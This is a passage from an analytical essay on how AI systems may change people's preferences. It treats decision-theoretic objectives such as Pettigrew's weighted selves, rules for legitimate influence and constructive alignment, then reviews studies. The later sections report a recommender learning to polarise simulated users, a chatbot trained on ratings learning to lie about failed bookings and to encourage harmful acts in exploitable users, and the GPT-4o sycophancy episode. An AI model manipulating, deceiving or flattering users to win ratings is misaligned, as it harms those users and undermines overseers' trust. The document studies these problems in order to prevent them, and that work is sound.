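| Total by influenced Bob's scores | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Neither self rates the mixed feed below inaction, and no other policy is better for one self without being worse for the other. ParetoUD therefore accepts the mixed feed, as it accepts football alone. Carroll and colleagues say the objective guarantees no harm to any self, but this is true only of the policy as a whole. A feed with enough good material could include a good deal of manipulation, and real feeds do contain plenty that people like. A designer could require agreement about each act of influence separately, but would then have to decide where one act ends and the next begins.

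### A weighted sum of selves

Compromise avoids vetoes by letting one self's gain outweigh another's loss. Pettigrew developed a theory of this kind for people making decisions about their own lives, after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. Adopting might change the values by which he would judge that choice. Pettigrew argues that a person facing such a choice should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values.

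Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that the collective should evaluate each possible outcome x by a weighted sum of the utilities that past, present and future selves give it:

G(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(x), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

The person then multiplies each G(x) by its probability under a given option, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The utilities come from all the selves, but the probabilities are the person's current ones, because a sensible person's current beliefs should already take account of what their other selves know or believe.

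The answer can depend on how finely the outcomes are described, so Pettigrew recommends that the descriptions include everything any of the selves cares about. For example, a woman at twenty might have given "becoming an accountant" a low score only because she thought accountants never travelled. If the outcomes specify how much travel the job involves, her mistaken belief no longer affects the sum, but her liking for travel does.

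According to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew thinks rationality requires only that the weights given to the different selves add up to 1, but that some choices of weights are more reasonable than others. A self should get more weight the more closely it is connected to the present self through shared memories and similar values. A past self should also get some weight if the person is now justly benefiting from its sacrifices. So a doctor whose younger self gave up years of evenings to study might have to give some weight to what that younger self wanted.

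### Bob with two sets of weights

Using Bob's original scores, we can calculate the weighted score of each action per step:

| Weight on natural Bob | Weight on influenced Bob | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −12 | −60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 |

The system leaves Bob alone if natural Bob's weight is above about 0.65. Below that, including when the selves have equal weights, it shows him the content at every step. The threshold is the same for a designer who doesn't know which Bob's scores are the true ones, because the arithmetic is the same. Here, though, the weight measures how much a self's view should matter rather than how likely it is to be correct.

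Weighting by similarity to the present self protects Bob if he starts out natural. If he starts out influenced, this weighting gives more weight to influenced Bob, so the system prevents his recovery, as it did under initial reward.

The weights also mean little until the two Bobs' scores are on a common scale. Pettigrew takes utilities to measure something real, namely how much a person values an outcome. On the rival view, a utility function only summarises a person's preferences, so a weighted sum across selves has no definite meaning. Pettigrew's view gives the sum a meaning, but one still has to work out how to convert one Bob's scores to the other's scale.

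One could look for something that both selves care about equally. Suppose natural Bob gives 20 points to getting rid of a toothache and influenced Bob gives 40. If a toothache is equally bad for both, influenced Bob's points are worth half as much, so we should halve them. Weighting the two selves equally then gives −20 for doing nothing and −25 for showing the content, so the system leaves Bob alone after all. This result depends on the assumption that a toothache is equally bad for both selves, which Bob's choices can't confirm.

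### Objections to the weighted sum

Burri mainly criticises the theory for giving little practical guidance, and illustrates this with one of Pettigrew's own cases. Fernando can sign up to a pension scheme that will irrevocably give a tenth of his pension to charity. He favours this now, but knows that once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The weighted sum supports either choice, depending on the weights. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self.

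Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will favour charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should reserve the money for portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, because anyone can add further considerations about the weights. It is therefore hard to find a case where the theory alone determines what someone should do.

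She still recommends the book, because she doubts any decision theory can do much better. The theory can also serve as a check. If no weights would justify a decision, something has probably gone wrong, as when real-time reward led a system to influence a person whose selves both objected. This may be enough for Fernando, who can think it over and then check his answer. It is less useful to a designer, because a system that maximises a weighted sum needs actual numbers to act.

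Another objection is that people can't adequately foresee how an experience unlike any they have had will change what they value. Pettigrew discusses arguments for this from L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss. Paul reviewed the book in 2022 and, according to Carroll and colleagues, wasn't convinced by it. The difficulty may be less serious for a system that has data about thousands of people who have already become parents or changed careers. Such data would help it predict what the later self will prefer, but wouldn't show how to weigh those preferences against the present ones.

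Carroll and colleagues point out that if the weights depend on who the person is now, they change whenever the person does, and the resulting plans can be inconsistent. Suppose an assistant always gives a weight of 0.8 to Derek's present self and 0.2 to his other self. While he is ambitious, a step as a poet scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the assistant plans for him to live as a poet. Once he is an unhappy poet, the weights have switched and another such step scores −6, so the assistant abandons the plan.

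Their other problem is that a self's scores may already reflect its opinion of the other selves. Natural Bob gives −100 to showing conspiracy content to a Bob who enjoys it, so he has presumably considered that enjoyment and decided it doesn't redeem the content. If the designer then adds influenced Bob's enjoyment with a weight of 0.2, the enjoyment is counted a second time, against natural Bob's judgement. Pettigrew separates "local" utilities, which express what a person values at one time, from "global" ones, which combine the local utilities of different times. The weighted sum needs local utilities, but a designer who asks people what they want may well get global ones.

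### Letting each self judge only its own life

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) offers an alternative. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a person making such a choice should ask how each of their possible future selves would evaluate the world that self would live in. Taylor the cook would judge life as a cook, and Taylor the teacher would judge life as a teacher. Selves who never come to exist therefore lose their veto. The Taylor who despises work, for example, would have no say about either career, because that Taylor would be living a different life.

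In Bob's case, however, the proposal seems to favour the conspiracy content, because natural Bob would give his quiet life 10 points per step, while influenced Bob would give his life 100. Comparing these numbers requires a common scale. It also requires trusting a self's opinion of its own life even if the system produced that self by manipulation, the weakness Carroll and colleagues point out. Bykvist's question may be sensible for someone choosing freely between careers, but it is a much less safe objective for a system that can shape the person who answers.

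Economists had faced the same difficulty in measuring welfare under changing tastes. Carroll and colleagues credit a 1953 paper by John Harsanyi with the first thorough treatment. He based welfare on what people say they prefer, and assumed that one can compare a person's utility before and after a change of taste. Suppose a woman who preferred pop concerts comes to prefer opera. Without Harsanyi's assumption, her rankings show what she would choose at each time, but not whether the change made her better off.

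Carl Christian von Weizsäcker took a similar approach in a 1971 paper on tastes that are changed by the economic process itself. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster later criticised von Weizsäcker's assumptions, asking whose perspective such a measure of welfare reflects and whether using it would be paternalistic. Those questions remain even if the comparison is possible, since knowing that the woman enjoys opera more doesn't settle whether anyone was entitled to change her taste.

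### Selves as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of different people, and some of its results apply directly to different selves. Suppose Taylor could also become a nurse, and the three working selves rank the careers as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor the cook | cook | teacher | nurse |
| Taylor the teacher | teacher | nurse | cook |
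| Taylor the nurse | nurse | cook | teacher |

Two of the three prefer cook to teacher, two prefer teacher to nurse, and two prefer nurse to cook, so majority voting produces a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can always give a consistent overall ranking if it must respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how the voters rank that pair, and prevent any one voter from always getting their way. ParetoUD avoids this problem by leaving many options unranked, and Pettigrew avoids it by using scores that he takes to be comparable.

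Comparable scores allow many kinds of compromise. Carroll and colleagues mention several standard ones and report that, in preliminary work, the usual measures of social welfare didn't necessarily lead to better influence than the objectives they had already studied. We can see how far apart the rules are by applying them to Bob's original scores and asking how often each would have the system show him conspiracy content:

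| Rule | Share of steps with the content |
|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of both selves' scores | 100% |
| Minimise the largest regret, meaning how far a self falls short of its own best policy | about 65% |
| Maximise the score of whichever self is worse off | about 35% |
| Maximise the product of the selves' gains over inaction, with no self allowed to lose | 0% |

All four are respectable ways of settling a dispute between two people. For Bob, they range from constant conspiracy content to none.

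The comparison with voters is also imperfect. Carroll and colleagues took the idea of unambiguous desirability from "individual rationality" in game theory, the requirement that nobody in a deal would do better by leaving it. People who can walk away from a deal have some power to negotiate better terms. Selves that don't exist yet, or that the system has already replaced, can't bargain or leave.

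The more serious difference is that the system influences who the voters will be. Carroll and colleagues discuss a 2013 model by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, in which a group makes a series of decisions while its members' preferences change. The best policy in that model may begin with actions everyone dislikes, if those actions bring people's later preferences into agreement.

Something similar happens to Bob if each self's weight is the share of time it spends in existence. Over ten steps, leaving him alone gives all the weight to natural Bob, for a weighted total of 100. Showing him the content throughout gives natural Bob one tenth of the weight and influenced Bob the other nine tenths:

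0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 1,000 = 800.

The system therefore does better by replacing natural Bob with an influenced Bob whose preferences will outweigh his. Fixing the weights in advance removes this incentive. But if influenced Bob's fixed weight is 0.2, his preferences count for a fifth of the total in deciding how to treat natural Bob, even when the system leaves Bob alone and influenced Bob never exists.

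## Rules about how preferences may change

Bob could come to believe a conspiracy theory because he read good evidence for it, or because his feed hid everything that contradicted it. If his scores before and after were the same in both cases, all the objectives discussed so far would treat the cases alike, because they only specify which of his selves should judge. Many people would say that how he came to change his mind matters most, but these objectives ignore it.

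### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann develops this view in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023). She argues that people's values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. Developers should therefore make sure that a system neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

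Legitimacy here depends on how the values change, not on whether the new values are good, much as a fair election can produce a bad government. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. A man suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Ammann provisionally explains the difference by saying that the man directs the change himself and could slow, stop or redirect it, while the cult weakens the woman's ability to do so. Someone whose video feed gradually turns them into a jazz fan is somewhere in between.

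A trajectory doesn't always show whether a person could have stopped a change. Suppose two AI trainers nudge Diana every day and she never objects. Only one would have stopped if she had asked, but their trajectories are identical, so an objective that scores only trajectories can't rank that one higher. The designer has to test how the system responds to refusals and make the rule a condition on the whole policy.

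### What it costs to steer a system

Being able to redirect a system doesn't help people much if doing so is too burdensome. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates this burden for a recommender that maximises the time people spend on it. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. Everyone stays longer on tempting items, even users who get more value from other items. For example, a woman may want calm music while she works but also love a singer whose songs distract her.

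To get calm music, the user has to skip the singer's songs often enough that they bring the recommender less listening time than calm music would. If she listens to the songs she doesn't skip for twice as long as she would listen to calm music, she has to skip more than half of them. When enough users share her taste, their willingness to skip can lead the recommender to offer calm music from the start. Otherwise it starts with the singer, and the user has to give something up to change what it recommends.

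Let r_a be the value she gets from a tempting item and r_b the value she gets from a calm one. She multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, which is below 1. Refusing the first tempting item gives her nothing now and r_b at every later step, while accepting tempting items gives her r_a at every step. Refusing is better if

γ r_b / (1 − γ) > r_a / (1 − γ),

which means that γ must be greater than r_a / r_b. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps she takes into account:

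1 / (1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a).

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the user has to look more than 5 steps ahead to stop accepting the tempting items. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look more than 10 steps ahead. A user who doesn't look that far ahead keeps accepting them, which scores higher under the recommender's objective.

A button for showing disinterest can lower this threshold, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose that effort subtracts 1 point, and the singer is again worth 8 points and keeps her listening twice as long as calm music. She can press the button and still play the song just under half the time, so the first step is worth about 3 points instead of 0. The horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

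These results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the recommender knows their strategies, and that their interests stay fixed during a session. The woman's impulses conflict with her judgement, which doesn't change. Natural Bob could use the button to reject conspiracy content, but if the system showed him some once anyway, influenced Bob would use the button to reject everything else.

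### Preferences about preferences

Another approach is to ask people what they want to want. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George argues that markets can give people desires they would rather not have. A company that makes someone crave its snacks profits from the craving, but doesn't compensate people harmed by a craving they wish they didn't have.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies a similar idea to recommenders. Ashton and Franklin object to methods that penalise every departure from how a user's preferences would naturally develop, because users sometimes welcome the way a recommender changes their tastes. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own present or future preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One author dislikes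 mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a system that served only his present tastes would never help him do so.

People also care about what causes their preferences to change. They may be happy for their tastes to develop through reading or experience, but not through manipulation. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether it is right.

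People may click on a guilty pleasure just as often as on something they are glad to enjoy, so a system can't easily learn their meta-preferences from clicks and has to ask them. But according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), developers have widely abandoned recommenders that use people's own ratings, because these recommenders predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to abandon them if the aim is to find out which behaviour people regret.

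### Scoring the change itself

A DR-MDP has no direct way to represent these preferences, because its reward R_θ(s, a, s′) doesn't depend on how the person changes during the step. A person can express a preference about influence only indirectly, through rewards that make influence optimal or not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

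We can write such a reward as

R_φ(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁).

Here θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the person's cognitive states before and after the step, and φ is the self who judges the step. This differs from putting θ in the state and using a single reward function, because each self can judge the same change differently.

Natural Bob's original reward function has only two scores, one for each action. The longer version can have four, for which we choose some numbers:

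| What happens to Bob during the step | Natural Bob's original score | Natural Bob's score with the change included |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing and stays natural | 10 | 10 |
| Sees the content and becomes influenced | −100 | −1,000 |
| Sees the content and stays influenced | −100 | −100 |
| Sees nothing and recovers | 10 | 200 |

Natural Bob can now object much more strongly to being converted than to seeing the content again afterwards. He can also give his recovery a high score.

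But rewarding preference changes creates a new risk. Suppose natural Bob scored his conversion at −100 and his recovery at 200, and the system used only his scores. Converting him and letting him recover would earn 100 points over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. The system would therefore keep converting him to earn the points for his recovery. To prevent this, the designer has to make sure that changing someone's preferences and then restoring them never scores more than leaving them unchanged for the same number of steps.

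The longer reward also doesn't remove the need for a trajectory objective. If each step is scored by the self who begins it, always showing the content earns −1,000 once and 100 at every later step. Over horizons of 13 steps or more, that total is still higher than the total for leaving Bob alone. A designer who thinks no amount of later enjoyment could justify the conversion has to forbid it rather than give it a low score.

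### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran use limits of this kind in their proposal, which they call constructive alignment. They start from three assumptions about people's preferences:

- Preferences have layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values.
- All of these layers change over time.
- People form their preferences partly through interaction, including with the systems that try to measure them.

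Their model separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app presents options. A developer can then ask whether a change in someone's preferences came from what the system learned to do or from the app's design.

The system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five "meta-preferences". Kanwal and Tran use this word for limits on how the system may change someone, so these are rules for the designer to adopt and not necessarily attitudes that the user holds:

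- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference, added up over time.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves the person's preferences away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences shouldn't be expected to grow.
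- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The first two rules do little to protect people by themselves. Alice's wish to be healthy conflicts with her appetite, and soothing her worries reduces that conflict. Influenced Bob endorses everything that made him who he is. But a policy has to satisfy all the rules, so the limit on factual errors could still rule out false reassurance for Alice or false theories for Bob.

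Bounded influence has the most explicit formulas. Let π₀ be the baseline policy, and let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The influence at step t is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ),

the distance between the average preferences under the system's policy and those under the baseline. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, with t running from 0 to T,

and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step. The first bound limits the total influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend the second to limit its speed.

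As written, the second bound limits how far preferences can move from the baseline, not how fast. Suppose someone's liking for a topic, measured from 0 to 1, would stay at 0 under the baseline, and δ_max is 0.2. The bound allows a jump to 0.2 in a single step, but a rise of 0.01 per step violates it at step 21. To limit speed, the designer would have to limit how much the gap from the baseline can grow in each step.

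The first bound counts a lasting change again at every step. A change of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses as much of the allowance as a complete change that lasts 10. Lasting harm therefore uses a lot of the allowance, but so do lasting benefits, such as a pupil's new liking for algebra. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by letting the baseline vary. In education, the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no tutor, but the designer then has to decide how much influence a good tutor should have.

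Both bounds compare only averages, which can hide large changes. Suppose a man would stay neutral about a political issue, at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A system that is equally likely to push him to either extreme leaves his average at 0, so this counts as no influence under both bounds. Constrained real-time reward would at least detect it, because it compares probabilities.

Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment. They leave open how to measure distances, how strict each limit should be and which baseline to use. They also accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. Their proposal is therefore more useful for identifying what a designer would have to specify than for judging whether such limits would work.

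### Who judges the rules?

The main objection to these rules is that preferences about change can also change. Natural Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, but influenced Bob may be glad that he did. The designer still has to choose φ in the longer reward function. Asking which attitude to the change Bob would rather have doesn't help, because each Bob may prefer his own attitude, and the same disagreement can arise at every higher level.

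Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then satisfy the new ones, but they don't know how easy this would be. They argue that meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. This stability offers some protection against accidental influence, but less against a system that benefits from changing meta-preferences, such as Alice's assistant.

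One way to stop the regress is to require consent before each change, so that the self who exists at that moment decides. But small changes can add up. Suppose it takes twenty steps to turn natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and at each step Bob is willing to go slightly further. He consents to every change, although the Bob who took the first step would have refused the last. Asking him about the whole route at the start would prevent this, but, like initial reward, it would also let him rule out changes he might later have good reasons to want.

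Another way is to adopt standards that don't depend on the user's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that AI systems should meet norms suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. On this view, a personal trainer may push a client in ways that a news feed may not push a reader.

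Changing Bob doesn't change such a norm, so the system can't make its behaviour acceptable just by converting him. People still have to choose the norm, but they can agree that a feed shouldn't deceive its readers without agreeing on which Bob has the better values. The regress could return on a larger scale, though, if systems used by millions of people shifted public opinion about what the norms should be. Norms are also hard to turn into training methods. Kanwal and Tran say that *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a related proposal about norms, roles and obligations, lacks mechanisms for training or control.

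A designer could also give people rights that hold regardless of what they currently want, such as a right not to be deceived and a right to make the system stop. It is hard to decide whether people should be able to waive these rights. If influenced Bob can waive his right not to be deceived, the system may have a reason to turn Bob into influenced Bob. But if nobody can waive the right to make a system stop, Alice can't have an assistant that refuses her later requests for junk food, and Ulysses can't have himself tied to the mast. Letting people waive a right only in advance would help both of them, but would again give an earlier self authority over a later one.

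### Applying the rules to Bob and Diana

Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers, so they are a good test of whether rules about process can do better than the earlier objectives. Suppose the conspiracy theories are false and Bob never asked for them, while Diana hired her trainer to push her and its nudges are honest.

| Rule | Showing natural Bob the content | Nudging tired Diana |
|---|---|---|
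| Preferences must stay as they would have been under inaction | forbidden | forbidden |
| The person must approve afterwards | allowed | allowed |
| The person must agree immediately beforehand | forbidden | forbidden |
| The person must have agreed when signing up | forbidden | allowed |
| The system must not create false beliefs | forbidden | allowed |

The first three rules treat Bob and Diana alike because they use only information that the two cases share. The last two can distinguish them only by using the added facts about consent and honesty, as we would expect from the unidentifiability argument.

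Suppose instead that Bob asks for evidence about a real cover-up and the system gives him an accurate account, while Diana's trainer gets her to exercise by inventing a heart problem. The rule against false beliefs now permits the influence on Bob and forbids the influence on Diana. These verdicts seem right, and they don't depend on whether exercise is better than an interest in conspiracies.

The rule about consent works for the delirious patient if he agreed to treatment while lucid. If he never had the chance, the designer needs a further rule about when someone is capable of refusing. Kanwal and Tran point out that bioethicists have developed accounts of this, which distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness.

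Some influence could still satisfy both rules that separate Bob from Diana. Suppose Bob signs up for a news feed that shows him only the true stories most likely to anger him. After a year he has no new false beliefs, but he has come to enjoy being angry. To rule this out, the designer would need to decide how much a feed may change what people enjoy, even when its stories are true.

The rules also don't determine which permitted behaviour the system should choose. An honest trainer that Diana hired could nudge her once a week or every hour. Diana would prefer fewer nudges when tired and more when energised, so the designer still has to choose a trajectory objective to decide between these preferences.

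## Whether trained systems learn to change people

In the worked examples, the system always finds the policy with the highest score, because we can calculate it. A real system finds its policy through training, and training may never come across the plan that turns natural Bob into influenced Bob. Someone who thinks it won't can accept all the calculations and still regard the choice of objective as academic. Someone who expects it to happen will think the choice is urgent. The disagreement involves four claims:

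- Capacity: the system is able to change people.
- Incentive: its objective gives it a higher score if it does.
- Learned behaviour: training leads it to do so.
- Lasting change: people stay changed after the interaction ends.

Some of these can be true without the others. A chatbot instructed to argue for a policy may have the capacity to change people without having learned anything from users' reactions, and a chatbot can learn to flatter people without changing what they want.

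### Persuasion on request

There is strong evidence that AI systems can change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. In one experiment, the persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for doing well. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

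The advantage seems to come from how much information the systems supplied. They averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

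These systems had instructions to persuade, so the results don't show what a system would learn from its users' ratings. People also gave their second rating right after the conversation, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Researchers first studied learned behaviour in simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the incentive and the learned behaviour separately. User tampering is "learnable" if a recommender could get more reward by changing the user's opinions. The recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it wouldn't have recommended if trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

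Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. Left-wing and right-wing users become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing articles from the other side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This assumption is loosely based on research about polarisation on social media.

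The recommender learned a three-stage plan. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's views. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on, and after that mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise centrists, on whom this strategy had no effect.

A rough calculation shows why such a plan can work. A strongly left-wing user in the simulation initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would bring about 12 clicks. Suppose that seeing eight right-wing articles raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75 per cent. Those eight articles followed by 22 left-wing ones would bring 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

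However, a much simpler recommender collected about as many clicks. It chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training settled on the polarising plan every time they repeated it, even though a less manipulative policy did about as well. The similar click totals could also mean that deliberate polarisation gained the recommender very few extra clicks, although the random articles would have polarised users slightly by accident.

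The researchers built the effect on users into the simulation, as in the other simulated feeds. They also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, unlike the versions that large companies use. The simulation therefore shows that a learner can discover a plan that works by changing people if such a plan exists, but not how often such plans exist in real feeds.

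### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the new version then talked to more users. Williams and colleagues repeated this in four kinds of situation:

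| Situation | How the simulated user behaves | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards support | to encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | can't see the failure, and tends to mark down replies that mention it | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | is undecided, and gives better ratings after trying it | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
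| Political questions | reveals an opinion and rewards agreement | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

At first, all the simulated users gave what Williams and colleagues call "gameable" feedback, meaning a chatbot could get better ratings from them by harmful means. This is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, since many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers reduced the share of gameable users in those conversations, eventually to 2 per cent. The chatbot still learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

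Ratings favour a chatbot that treats gameable users differently. Suppose that 2 per cent of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while all other users approve only of honest advice. Honest advice for everyone wins approval 98 per cent of the time, and encouragement for everyone wins it 2 per cent of the time. A chatbot that can tell the users apart can win approval every time. This is only two percentage points better than giving everyone honest advice, but the ratings don't penalise the chatbot for targeting gameable users.

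Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety-training data into every round. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-style talk, even when the safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might wrongly have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The second model was worse at recognising this as harmful than it was at recognising the lies.

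Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no effect of the training, and they never showed one when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

This is strong evidence that chatbots can learn through training to exploit ratings, but less of it is about changing people than the word "manipulation" suggests. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the conversation ended after one exchange, and the simulated user had the harmful wish or extreme opinion from the start. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and give them what they would reward. Only the advice task closely resembles Bob's case, because there the chatbot led undecided users to do something harmful and then give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

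They also tried training over as many as ten steps to see whether longer horizons made the behaviour worse. This training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, but they didn't test a chatbot that changes what someone wants over weeks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

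Something similar then happened with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the model more agreeable. It says that changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have contributed.

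Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and released the model because of the users' positive reactions.

If OpenAI's account is right, real users' ratings favoured agreeable answers, and training on those ratings made a widely used model more agreeable. The incentive in the simulations would then also exist outside them. But the account comes from the company itself, and it describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also includes no measurements of the users, so we can't tell whether a few days of flattery changed anyone.

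In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says it will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, a longer horizon should help when flattery disappoints people later, but it could also reward slower ways of changing what they want.

### Experiments with agreeable and companionable chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and half got a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, the people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also about half a point less willing to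 apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern among 804 people who read about invented conflicts. The *Science* version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

A single conversation clearly affected people's judgement. But both groups in the live experiment used a chatbot, so the difference could be partly because the non-sycophantic one made people doubt themselves. That doubt might be an improvement for someone who really was in the wrong.

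Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot.

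They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with other people, though, and the study found no significant effect on their intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. Both significant differences are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The advice result isn't quite a before-and-after comparison, because the question changed. At the start, people said how they felt about getting advice from AI chatbots in general, but in the weekly surveys they said how they felt about getting it from the chatbot they were using. The difference between the groups may therefore show only that people thought better of the sycophantic chatbot, which would fit with the difference appearing early in the study.

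*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with its user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. For four weeks, 2,028 people each talked to one of five versions every weekday. Another 1,506 had one conversation and returned a month later.

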